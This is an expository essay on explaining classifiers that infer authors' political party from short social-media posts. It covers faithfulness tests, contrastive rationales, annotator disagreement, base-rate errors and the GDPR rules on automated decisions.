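One post often contains very little evidence about its author's politics, and no explanation method can add any. Even a perfectly faithful rationale may therefore explain a prediction that was little better than a guess.

### One post or many

Early studies reported accuracies above 90% for predicting whether a Twitter user was a Republican or a Democrat. Cohen and Ruths (2013), in *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter*, argued that these figures were too optimistic because researchers had tested their classifiers on people who were easy to classify. They compared politicians, "active" users who stated their politics in their profiles, and "modest" users who discussed politics without naming a side. The classifier could use each user's latest 1,000 tweets.

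| Users | Number | Accuracy | Accuracy of always guessing the larger party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians | 397 | 91% | 51% |
| Active | 1,837 | 84% | 53% |
| Modest | 262 | 68% | 60% |

For politically modest users, the classifier was only eight percentage points more accurate than labeling everyone a Democrat. Most people are probably even harder to classify, since Cohen and Ruths could assign a party to only about 3% of the 10,000 ordinary accounts they started with. *Party Prediction for Twitter* (2023) lists methods with accuracies from 66% to 97% and similarly notes that sampling hyper-partisan or very active users makes the task easier.

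Language models can now infer political alignment from posts without training on labeled examples. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to guess the party of 3,511 members of the debating site Debate.org who had stated their party. They did the same for about 2,000 Reddit users who were popular in either a conservative or a Democratic community. They classified each user by a majority vote over the texts GPT-4o was most confident about. The table shows F1 scores, where random guessing would get 0.5.

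| What GPT-4o read | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| One text on any topic | 0.647 | 0.624 |
| One text, not about politics | 0.619 | 0.606 |
| A user's non-political texts, combined | 0.685 | 0.799 |
| A user's political texts, combined | 0.750 | 0.829 |

Even in the first two rows, each text was more than a single short post. On Debate.org, it was everything a user wrote in a debate. On Reddit, it was all of a user's comments in one community, joined together because nearly nine in ten comments had five tokens or fewer. The score for a single comment would presumably be lower. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may pick up more signals, but they can't use evidence that isn't in the post.

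Combining texts helps because some of the errors cancel. If a model were right about 62% of an author's posts and its errors were independent, a majority vote over 25 posts would be right about 89% of the time. Real errors aren't independent, since a conservative who sounds liberal in one post probably sounds liberal in others. Still, a model's accuracy on whole accounts is a poor guide to its accuracy on single posts. At 62% accuracy per post, more than a third of the rationales would be reasons for a wrong label.

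Accuracy also depends on the post. GPT-4o's F1 rose from about 0.5 where its reported confidence was lowest to above 0.8 where it was highest. A program could therefore refuse to label posts below a confidence threshold, instead of explaining a label that is close to a random guess.

### Erasure on a dozen words

Short posts also cause problems for the tests of faithfulness. Here is a shorter version of the gun-law tweet, with 12 words:

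> Another gun law won't stop criminals. Enforce the laws we already have.

DeYoung and colleagues average their erasure scores over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens. In a film review of 800 words, the smallest of these cutoffs is eight words. In this tweet, the first two are less than one word each, so the result depends on how the program rounds:

| Cutoff | Words | Rounded down | Rounded up |
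|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.12 | 0 | 1 |
| 5% | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| 10% | 1.2 | 1 | 2 |
| 20% | 2.4 | 2 | 3 |
| 50% | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Suppose that deleting the top one, two, three and six words lowers Red's probability by 0.10, 0.18, 0.22 and 0.30. The average comprehensiveness is then 0.12 if the program rounds the number of words to delete down, and 0.18 if it rounds up. Rounding alone therefore changes the score by 0.06, about as much as the difference between attention and LIME on DeYoung and colleagues' film reviews.

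The 50% cutoff has a different problem, which is that a random deletion can change the label by reversing what the tweet says. Deleting six of the 12 words at random removes "won't" half the time. About one time in seven, it removes "won't" but leaves both "gun" and "law", and the remaining words may well look like support for a new law. Losing one "won't" would hardly matter in a long review.

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, tested explanation methods on tweets labeled by sentiment, along with film reviews and sentence pairs. They masked 0 to 100% of the tokens in steps of 10%, measured the area under the resulting curve and compared it with the area for random scores. Gradient-based methods did best overall. The tweets average 20.5 tokens, so each step masks only about two. Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues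 (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, included posts of five words or fewer, where deleting one word removes at least a fifth of the text.

Atanasova and colleagues' data also show why matching people's highlights is weaker evidence of a good explanation for tweets. People marked an average of 10 tokens per tweet as evidence for its sentiment, nearly half the tweet, compared with about 7% of a film review. A program that highlighted words at random would therefore be right about half the time on a tweet. *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (2022), which includes the same experiments, also reports that the models with the most faithful explanations weren't necessarily those whose explanations best matched people's.

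#### Counting words instead of percentages

One remedy is to delete a fixed number of words. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* does this for several numbers of tokens, records whether the label changes each time, and averages the results. It then compares this average with the one from random deletions of the same size.

Comparing an explanation with random sets of words matters because a poor explanation can still get a good raw score. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) kept the 20% of words that each explanation ranked highest and counted how often they preserved the prediction better than 50 random sets of the same size. They tested seven language models on four English tasks with two explanation methods. When they deleted the remaining words, the explanations did worse than random sets more often than better in 18 of the 56 combinations.

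Another version of the test replaces the remaining words with words from other texts, which keeps the length the same. On short sentences from film reviews, deletion tended to make the explanations look better, while on full reviews most models did better with replacement. The largest gap was on sentence pairs, where Llama 3.2's attention weights beat random sets 86% of the time with deletion but 43% with replacement. A rationale for a short post could therefore pass or fail depending on how the test removes words.

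A very short text contains few distinct random sets to compare an explanation with. Basu and Chakraborty illustrate their test with "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", where the pair "gorgeous" and "seductive" beats 46 of 50 random pairs. Five words make only ten pairs, so about five of the 50 draws should be that same pair, which can't beat itself. A result of 46 is therefore about as good as possible.

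This suggests that trying every set of words would be a better test for short posts. The 12-word tweet has 66 pairs of words and 220 sets of three, few enough to test them all. A highlighted pair could then get an exact rank, such as third out of 66. The shortened tweets would still read unnaturally, but the result would no longer depend on rounding or chance.

Even a good ranking of a post's words would apply to only one trained classifier. *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024) compares the explanations of 100 equivalent versions of a news classifier for two short texts. Every token counted as relevant for at least some versions. A confident prediction can also have an unfaithful explanation. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), the top-ranked words mattered more than random ones on average across 1,000 utterances. But the correlation between a prediction's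 confidence and its deletion score ranged from −0.38 to 0.25 across setups, so in some of them more confident predictions tended to have less faithful explanations.

### What the words leave out

Some posts don't contain the answer at all:

> Enough is enough. Our kids deserve to feel safe at school. Call your senator tonight.

A liberal might write "Enough is enough" in a post to demand background checks, and a conservative might write it to demand armed guards. Suppose the training data contain 100 posts with identical text, 60 from Blue accounts and 40 from Red ones. A classifier that uses only the text can do no better than label them all Blue and get 40 wrong. "Enough is enough" might be a faithful rationale for all 100 labels, including the wrong ones. If one of the posts were a reply to someone asking for armed guards, a person reading the thread would know what the author wanted,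 but the classifier's input doesn't include the thread.

Quotation and irony can reverse the meaning of a post's words. In "'Another gun law won't stop criminals.' Tell that to the parents in my town," most of the words that favor Red belong to someone the author disagrees with. If the classifier ignores the quotation marks and predicts Red, erasure will correctly highlight the quoted sentence as the reason for the prediction. Similarly, "Great, another gun law. I'm sure the criminals are terrified" contains praise for a law that the author opposes.

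Researchers often remove such posts, or their context, before they start. *ChatGPT-4 Outperforms Experts and Crowd Workers in Annotating Political Twitter Messages* (2023) tests how accurately a politician's party can be guessed from a single tweet. It excludes replies, retweets and tweets with links. It also excludes tweets under 100 characters, on the grounds that they are too short for political content. The 12-word gun-law tweet has 71 characters and would have been excluded, although it is plainly political. Some of the remaining tweets were still "nearly impossible to guess", such as one mourning a friend.

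Text classifiers also miss the images in a post. *Cross-Modal Rationale Transfer for Explainable Humanitarian Classification on Social Media* (Nguyen, Rudra and Nejdl, 2026) classified tweets from natural disasters by, for example, whether they reported damage or a rescue. Using text and image together gave results 5 to 6% better than using either alone. One of the tweets says that a hurricane "ripped the roofs off these homes", where "these homes" are the ones in the photograph. Disaster photographs usually match the text, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that this may not hold for social media in general. A political post with a sarcastic caption would be an exception, and including the image might improve results there by much more than 5 or 6%.

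#### Reactions to an event

A post can also reflect what happened that day more than who wrote it. Kaeberlein and Alikanhi (2025), in *Reversing Causal Assumptions*, studied 23,801 comments by American football fans during games. They trained a classifier to predict from a comment how likely the fan's team was to win at that moment, then scored the words. "Terrible" and "worst" were associated with losing, while "catch" and "drive" were associated with winning. The game changes what fans write, and the word scores show only an association, not an effect of the words on the game.

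The same applies to posts about guns after a mass shooting, Ahn's example of what an analyst might study. Suppose that Red accounts mostly offered prayers that week and Blue accounts mostly demanded a new law. A classifier trained on those posts could learn to associate "prayers" with Red. Its rationale for labeling a post about a sick neighbor Red might then be "prayers". That rationale would be faithful to the classifier, even though the association came from one week's reactions to a shooting.

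### Hashtags and names that change sides

In a short post, a single hashtag or name can outweigh everything else. *Visualizing Communication on Social Media* (2012) cites a study in which hashtags alone identified users' political affiliation with 83.5% accuracy. People use hashtags to show which conversation a post belongs to, which also makes them useful to a classifier. But hashtags go out of use quickly, and different people use different ones.

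When Cohen and Ruths collected their tweets in May 2012, #obamacare and #jobsact were among the politicians' ten most common hashtags, but they ranked 4,113th and 2,458th among modest users. Of the features that best separated the two parties in either group, only 9% were on both groups' lists. Topics were also less distinctive among modest users, with 61% of the topics associated with either party associated with both, compared with 37% for politicians.

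A classifier trained on politicians correctly classified only 66% of modest users, and one trained on modest users correctly classified 54% of politicians. (The paper's introduction gives the first figure as 11%, which conflicts with its results.) The second classifier's rationales for those politicians could have been faithful, but they would have described a vocabulary that politicians hardly use.

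Other words show that a post is political without showing which side it is on. Lee and colleagues averaged GPT-4o's confidence over all the texts that contained a given word. The average was high for "abortion" and "minimum wage" even though Republicans and Democrats used them about equally often, so the model must have used the surrounding words to choose a party. Highlighting "abortion" would help explain why the model chose a party at all, but not why it chose Republican rather than Democrat. The average was also high for "Tesla" and "Taylor Swift", but the politics of a brand or a singer's fans can change within a few years.

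The tweet thanking Senator Hale shows what such changes do to a rationale. Suppose that Hale retires and engineers retrain the classifier on newer tweets. A year later, liberals take up the tweet's hashtag after a flood, and the engineers retrain it again. The table shows how much each part of the tweet adds to Red's lead:

| Classifier | "Hale" | #SmallTownStrong | Other words | Red's lead | Label |
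|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.7 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.9 | Red |
| After Hale retires | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.3 | Red |
| After the flood | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.5 | Blue |

The tweet's text is the same in every row. After the first retraining, the label stays Red, but the main reason for it changes from the name to the hashtag. After the second, the hashtag counts toward Blue. Each rationale would be faithful to the classifier that produced it, so anyone who saves a rationale should also save the date and the classifier version.

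If nobody retrains the classifier, the rationale stays the same and gets harder to defend. It would still read "Red because of Hale" for a new tweet that mentions a different Hale. To measure how much a classifier depends on such cues, researchers can test it on posts from a later year, or mask every name and hashtag and see how much of its accuracy remains.

### Words that people mark as evidence

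The most closely related studies of rationales for short posts are about hate speech. Many use HateXplain, a dataset of about 20,000 posts from Twitter and Gab that Binny Mathew and colleagues published in 2021. Three annotators labeled each post as normal, offensive or hate speech and marked the words that supported their choice.

The annotators often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa, was 0.42 for the labels and 0.49 for the marked words. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a post that attacks immigrants, refugees and liberals. Two annotators called it hate speech and the third called it merely offensive. Only the third marked "idiot", "refugees" and "culture", but they didn't mark "illegal", as both of the others did.

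A common measure of overlap is the number of words that both annotators marked, divided by the number that either marked. The two annotators who agreed on this post's label have an overlap of 5/6, or 0.83. Their overlaps with the third annotator are lower, at 5/9 and 4/9. The average over the whole dataset is only 0.35. A majority vote would hide these differences, so Muscato and colleagues also trained models on "soft" rationales, which give partial weight to a word that only one of three annotators marked. The model trained on soft rationales marked "idiot" and "refugees" in this post, and their ordinary model did not.

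Annotators would probably disagree at least as much about political posts. Their marks would also mean something different, because people can judge from the text whether a post is hateful but can't see which party its author supports. If they mark "law-abiding owners" as evidence of a conservative author, they are recording what they think conservatives sound like. Comparing a program's highlights with such marks would test whether the highlights match the annotators' stereotypes.

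#### When the measures conflict

Muscato and colleagues also compared two ways of teaching a model from the marked words. MRP trains the model to fill in hidden marks and then to label posts. SRA trains the model's attention to match the marks while the model learns the labels. For both, they took the attention weights as the model's rationale. The soft versions of the tests weaken each word in proportion to its attention instead of deleting some words.

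| Measure on HateXplain | MRP | SRA | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.704 | 0.696 | MRP |
| Overlap with people's marks | 0.141 | 0.539 | SRA |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.479 | 0.417 | MRP |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.067 | −0.013 | SRA |
| Soft comprehensiveness | 0.652 | 0.442 | MRP |
| Soft sufficiency | 0.145 | 0.283 | MRP |

SRA matches people far better than MRP does, which is expected because it trains attention to do so. On sufficiency, though, SRA scores better when the test deletes whole words, and MRP scores better when it only weakens them. The results come from a single random seed, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

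Across all of Muscato and colleagues' models, comprehensiveness and sufficiency were strongly negatively correlated. Because low sufficiency is good, this means that models that did well on one measure tended to do well on the other, although Muscato and colleagues call the relationship a trade-off. The ordinary and soft versions of each measure conflicted more. On a second dataset, of Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians, the two versions of comprehensiveness had almost no correlation, and the two versions of sufficiency had a slightly negative one. Anyone who reports one of these scores for a political post should therefore say how the test removed the words.

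#### Scoring a written reason

Language models usually give their reasons in sentences. Hu and Lee (2026), in *HateXScore*, score such explanations of hate speech labels by averaging four parts:

- whether the explanation states a conclusion
- how much the probability of "hateful" changes when a program masks the words that the explanation quotes
- whether it names a protected group
- whether these fit together, so that a "hateful" label comes with a named group and a quotation that matters

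The second part tests faithfulness, and it distinguishes models with similar accuracy. On HateXplain, Mistral 7B was slightly more accurate than LLaMA 8B (67% and 64%), but its quotations scored only 0.195, compared with 0.640 for LLaMA's. The separate scores are more useful than their average, which was still 0.583 for Mistral because it always stated a conclusion and usually named a group.

Hu and Lee's rule gives an explanation zero for its quotation if it quotes the whole post, because such a quotation doesn't explain anything. The rule is sensible for a long post but doubtful for a very short one, where every word may matter. In one of their own examples, a three-word post calls for hatred of white people. The dataset labels it non-hateful, but Gemma 9B calls it hateful and quotes all three words. Under the rule, the quotation should score 0, bringing the overall score down to 0.5. Hu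 and Lee instead report a perfect 1, and a human reader would probably agree with that score.

They also had three annotators judge 600 explanations written by GPT-4o. The annotators agreed about the quotations with a kappa of 0.758, and including the automatic score as a fourth judge raised the kappa slightly, to 0.783. This supports the score as a measure of whether a quotation is relevant, but doesn't show that the quotation influenced the model.

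When a model's prediction differed from the dataset's label, the annotators agreed with the model 75% of the time if its explanation scored above 0.5, and 23% of the time otherwise. A good explanation can therefore point to a wrong label in hate speech data, where rereading the post can show whether the label is right. Using the score that way for political groups would be a mistake. If a program classifies a post as Red but its author is a registered Democrat, a persuasive explanation doesn't change the author's party.

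The masking test would work here with one change. Hu and Lee measure only the probability of "hateful", and when a model calls a post non-hateful, they give a higher score if masking the quotation makes less difference. That makes sense if "non-hateful" just means that nothing hateful is present. But Blue isn't merely the absence of Red, so an explanation of either label should quote words that affect the prediction. For "why Red rather than Blue?", a program should mask the quoted words and measure the change in the pairwise probability of Red against Blue. It could also check whether the explanation mentions the foil, instead of checking for a protected group.

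## What a rationale tells its reader about the person

A rationale can pass every test of faithfulness and still mislead its reader. Evidence that contrastive rationales help people understand a model is mixed, and even a good rationale reveals little about who wrote the post.

### What readers gain from a named foil

Advocates of contrastive explanations often argue that people explain things contrastively anyway. Eberle and colleagues tested this with 100 short biographies of psychologists, surgeons, nurses, dentists and physicians. In one version of the task, annotators marked the words that showed why a biography described, say, a surgeon. In the other, they marked the words that showed why it described a surgeon rather than a physician. Three people marked each biography.

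Naming a foil cut the average rationale from eight words to four. In one surgeon's biography, annotators marked "medical degree" only when no foil was named. Physicians have medical degrees too, so Lipton's difference condition would also exclude the phrase.

Eberle and colleagues conclude that people don't necessarily explain in a contrastive way. Annotators agreed about as well across versions of the task as within one version, with a kappa across versions of 0.40 to 0.73, depending on the occupation. But kappa can be that high even when the foil makes a large difference. Suppose a biography has 60 words, and annotators mark eight of them without a foil and only four of those eight with one. Kappa is then 0.63, although the foil has halved the number of marked words. The results are therefore compatible with people starting from the same evidence and, when given a foil, leaving out whatever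 the two occupations share.

The foil often made less difference to models. Eberle and colleagues trained three sizes each of RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5 on four datasets. They scored words with LRP, gradient times input and the gradient norm. On the two sentiment datasets, ordinary and contrastive LRP rationales agreed almost perfectly (0.99), as expected with two classes. The table shows how ordinary and contrastive scores correlated on the datasets with more classes.

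| Model | Five medical occupations | Eight classes of animals |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.88 to 0.93 | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| GPT-2 | 0.74 to 0.78 | 0.70 to 0.86 |
| T5 | 0.38 to 0.62 | 0.54 to 0.79 |

The two kinds of scores were also more alike when the model was more certain of its label, especially for RoBERTa. A foil therefore matters most in close decisions, which are common when the input is one short post.

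Contrastive model rationales matched people's marks about as well as ordinary ones did, with a difference of at most 0.06 over all five occupations. But a model couldn't score better in this comparison by being brief, because Eberle and colleagues kept as many of its top words as people had marked.

#### Predicting what the model will do

Matching people's marks shows that a rationale is plausible. Whether it helps a reader understand the model is a separate question. In the user study by Yin and Neubig, contrastive scores made students slightly better at guessing which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. Splitting the answers by whether GPT-2 had preferred the correct word gives a less encouraging picture:

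| Explanation shown | Students' accuracy, GPT-2 right | Students' accuracy, GPT-2 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 48.3% |
| Gradient times input | 78.3% | 49.8% |
| Contrastive gradient times input | 79.0% | 52.3% |
| Erasure | 79.0% | 47.3% |
| Contrastive erasure | 77.0% | 52.3% |

The students probably tended to pick the word that made sense, which works when the model is right. When GPT-2 was wrong, they did about as well as chance, whatever explanation they saw. Each percentage for the explanations comes from about 400 answers and has a standard error of up to 2.5 points, so 52.3% is hardly distinguishable from chance. This is discouraging for group labels, because readers most need help when the label is wrong.

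Rules and examples have a similar limit. *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) compared contrastive rules, contrastive examples and no explanation. A fictional system advised a patient with type 1 diabetes to take more or less insulin than usual, depending on factors such as planned exercise and hours of sleep. Participants practiced on 18 cases, then predicted the system's advice in 30 new ones and named the factor that would decide it.

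In *Evaluating XAI*, rules helped people name the deciding factor, but neither rules nor examples helped them predict the system's advice. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, so unfaithful explanations can't be the reason. A reader who sees "Red rather than Blue because it does not appeal to fairness" may likewise remember that fairness mattered but be unable to guess the next tweet's label.

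#### Trust, preference and skill

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, studied a simulated pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. (BDI agents choose their actions using explicit beliefs, desires and intentions.) The analysis covers 104 participants, who saw full explanations, contrastive ones or none. They preferred contrastive explanations in two of the six scenarios, preferred full ones in two, and had no clear preference in the other two.

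Contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones. On a five-point scale, the median trust rating was 3.5 against 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. But neither kind produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, people who saw no explanation were more confident that the system had acted correctly than people who saw a full one.

Winikoff suspects that a poorly chosen foil explains some of the preferences for full explanations. In one scenario, the contrastive explanation covered why the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula rather than by tossing it, so it left out that the pancake was ready to flip. Someone who had never thought of tossing it might have wanted to know that.

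More trust was a good result in that study because the systems were trustworthy. For a classifier that mislabels many posts, an explanation that increases trust without helping people spot mistakes would do harm.

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024), an experiment in which 628 people had to recommend exercise. A separate model predicted what an average person would choose, and the explanation contrasted that choice (the foil) with the AI's recommendation. People who saw these explanations improved their skill at the task more than people who saw one-sided explanations, and their decisions with the AI's help were no less accurate. People learned less when the foil was random than when it was predicted, though the difference was only marginally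 significant.

This is a good reason to choose a foil the reader has in mind. However, the people in this experiment were learning a task from a system that gave good advice. Someone who learns from a political classifier's rationales may only learn to guess groups the way the classifier does, with the same mistakes and stereotypes.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Suppose a display shows "Red rather than Blue because it opens with 'Folks'". A reader could take this to mean any of the following:

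1. The classifier used "Folks" to choose Red over Blue.
2. Opening a post with "Folks" is evidence that its author is conservative.
3. The author of this post is a conservative.

A faithful rationale supports only the claim about the classifier, which anyone with access to the classifier can check by editing the post. The claim about evidence depends on how people write. Checking it requires counting posts by known conservatives and liberals, preferably from the place where somebody plans to use the classifier. The claim about the author depends on everything else known about that person, and asking them may be the easiest way to check it.

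The classifier may have learned to associate "Folks" with conservatives from a few talk-radio hosts. If other conservatives don't use the word more than liberals do, a rationale that cites it is faithful to the classifier, but the word isn't evidence of anyone else's politics. Conversely, opposing new gun laws may be good evidence that an author is conservative even if the classifier ignored it.

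The word that the classifier used can also be real evidence for a label that is probably wrong. Suppose that 2% of conservatives' posts and 1% of liberals' posts open with "Folks", and that one author in ten on a forum is conservative and the rest are liberal. Seeing the word doubles the odds that the author is conservative, from 1:9 to 2:9. The probability rises from 10% to 18%, so an author labeled Red because of the word is still probably a liberal.

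Some cues are statistically informative but unacceptable as reasons. Eberle and colleagues found gendered words among the five highest-scoring words in the models' rationales, most often for nurses and surgeons, but their annotators never marked such a word. Most of the nurses in the data are women, so "she" helps to predict "nurse", but being a woman doesn't make somebody a nurse, and the annotators evidently didn't regard it as a reason.

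### Profiles that don't fit every member

A reader who believes the label may also assume that the author has the group's other traits. A few descriptions are true of every member of a group. For example, every registered Democrat has registered to vote. But most patterns that a program finds in data are true of the group as a whole and not of every member. Ahn and colleagues call this kind of description a non-distributive profile, and warn that people who rely on one may judge individuals by traits those individuals don't have.

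Suppose that 70% of the conservatives in a dataset oppose new gun laws, 70% want tougher sentences and 70% avoid appeals to fairness. Each statement describes most conservatives, but if the three traits are independent, only 34% fit the "typical" profile that combines them.

Averages are just as easy to misapply. Suppose Dominance scores follow a bell curve in both groups, and the Red average is higher by half a standard deviation. With enough tweets, this difference would be highly statistically significant. Yet a randomly chosen Red tweet would score higher than a randomly chosen Blue tweet only 64% of the time.

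Ahn and colleagues point out that more accurate classification wouldn't solve this problem. Even if a classifier identified every conservative correctly, many of them would still favor new gun laws. The rationale "because it does not appeal to fairness" describes a single tweet. Readers who conclude that the tweet's author doesn't care about fairness go beyond that description, since a 22-word tweet leaves out nearly everything its author cares about.

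### Most of the Red labels can be wrong

How often a label is right also depends on how common the group is. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 81% of posts by Red authors and 81% of posts by Blue authors, which is about as accurate as TribalGram's network. A researcher uses it on a forum where 10% of the authors are Red, taking one post from each of 1,000 authors:

| Author | Posts | Labeled Red | Labeled Blue |
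|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 100 | 81 | 19 |
| Blue | 900 | 171 | 729 |
| Total | 1,000 | 252 | 748 |

Of the 252 posts labeled Red, only 81 have a Red author, so a Red label is right about 32% of the time, compared with 97% for a Blue label. The classifier is 81% accurate overall, but labeling every post Blue would be 90% accurate. The classifier would have to label 90% of each group correctly for even half of its Red labels on this forum to be right.

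All 171 posts mistakenly labeled Red come with rationales. A foil tree can give a rule for any post in a Red leaf by comparing that leaf with a Blue one, and erasure can rank the words of any post. The rationales for the mistakes have the same form as those for the correct labels and can be just as faithful to the classifier. A reader who sees one rationale at a time has no obvious way to tell that about two in three posts labeled Red were written by Blue authors.

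A classifier's stated confidence has the same problem if its training data had a different mix of groups. Suppose the classifier learned from equal numbers of Red and Blue posts and gives the gun-law tweet a probability of 0.80 for Red. If that figure is accurate for an even mix, and each group writes the same way on the forum, the correction for the forum is:

odds of Red = (0.80 / 0.20) × (0.10 / 0.90) = 0.44

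These odds correspond to a probability of 31%, so the label should be Blue.

The correction doesn't change the contrastive word scores. It subtracts 2.2 from Red's lead for every post, including versions with a word masked, so masking a word lowers the lead by the same amount as before. If "criminals" favored Red by 0.8, it still does. The label changes, but the word scores are as faithful as before because they don't reflect how rare conservatives are on the forum.

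### Contesting a label or believing it

The best argument for showing rationales is that people can use them to find mistakes. If the highlights fall on a quotation, for example, the author can point out that somebody else said those words. Someone labeled Red for thanking Senator Hale could explain that Hale is their senator. Without a rationale, they could say the label was wrong but not where the classifier went wrong. Rationales also help developers find stereotyped cues that an accuracy figure wouldn't show, such as the gendered words in the occupation classifiers.

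The argument against giving a reason is that it makes a guess look like a finding. Buçinca and colleagues cite studies across a range of tasks in which people who received AI recommendations with one-sided explanations followed incorrect advice. One suggested cause is that people process explanations only superficially. Contrastive explanations may prompt more thought, but they can also be persuasive. Participants in Robeer's experiment were more willing to act on a decision when its explanation was contrastive. None of these studies used political labels, so the size of the effect for those labels is unknown.

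I think what a rationale tells its reader about the person depends mostly on who is reading. The author of a post already knows their own politics, so a convincing rationale is unlikely to mislead them. A developer can compare hundreds of rationales and look for patterns. The risk of being misled is greatest for a third party, such as an employer or a moderator, who knows nothing else about the author and has to decide how to treat them. That reader needs to know how often Red labels are right among the people in question. On the forum above, a display could show "about one in three Red labels here is correct" next to the rationale, and describe the post rather than its author as Red.

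### What EU law requires

European law gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions, mainly so that they can contest them. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) set out what such an explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet.

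The company told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the information she received suggested that her credit was very good. The Austrian court that referred the case saw clear signs that this was untrue, since the actual profiling had rated her as unable to pay €10 a month. If so, the company's explanation was unfaithful.

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice held that this means an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough.

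In the terms used here, the explanation has to be both faithful and readable. The CJEU suggested that the Austrian court could accept an account of how far a change in the woman's data would have led to a different result. A similar explanation for a classifier of posts would show an edit that changes the label. The CJEU didn't specify which change to report when several would alter the result, which leaves room for the cherry-picking that Hinns and colleagues describe.

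A company can't refuse access simply by calling its method a trade secret. It must give the information it considers protected to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access in such cases.

The ruling covers only decisions under Article 22(1) of the GDPR, which are based solely on automated processing, including profiling, and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the CJEU held in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment that a credit score counts as such a decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding on a contract. The company that produces a score can therefore fall under this article even if another company acts on it.

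A researcher who labels tweets to study a debate would therefore normally fall outside the ruling, because the labels have no such effect on the people who wrote the tweets. A landlord who automatically rejected applicants labeled Red would probably fall within it. It is harder to judge a case where a person makes the final decision but relies heavily on the label, though the SCHUFA reasoning suggests that a token human check wouldn't be enough to avoid the rule.

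For political labels, the quality of the explanation may matter less than whether the label can be used at all. Article 22(4) generally prohibits basing such decisions on special categories of personal data, which include political opinions. The exceptions require explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, along with suitable safeguards. A predicted political label presumably counts as data about political opinions, so the landlord would need one of those exceptions before using it, however good the explanation was.

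These rules may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR, including to Article 22. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights group EDRi, reports that an early compromise text in the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the changes to that article. The Council agreed on its negotiating position on October 21, 2026, according to its announcement, *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the European Parliament still had to settle its own position before negotiations on the final text could begin.
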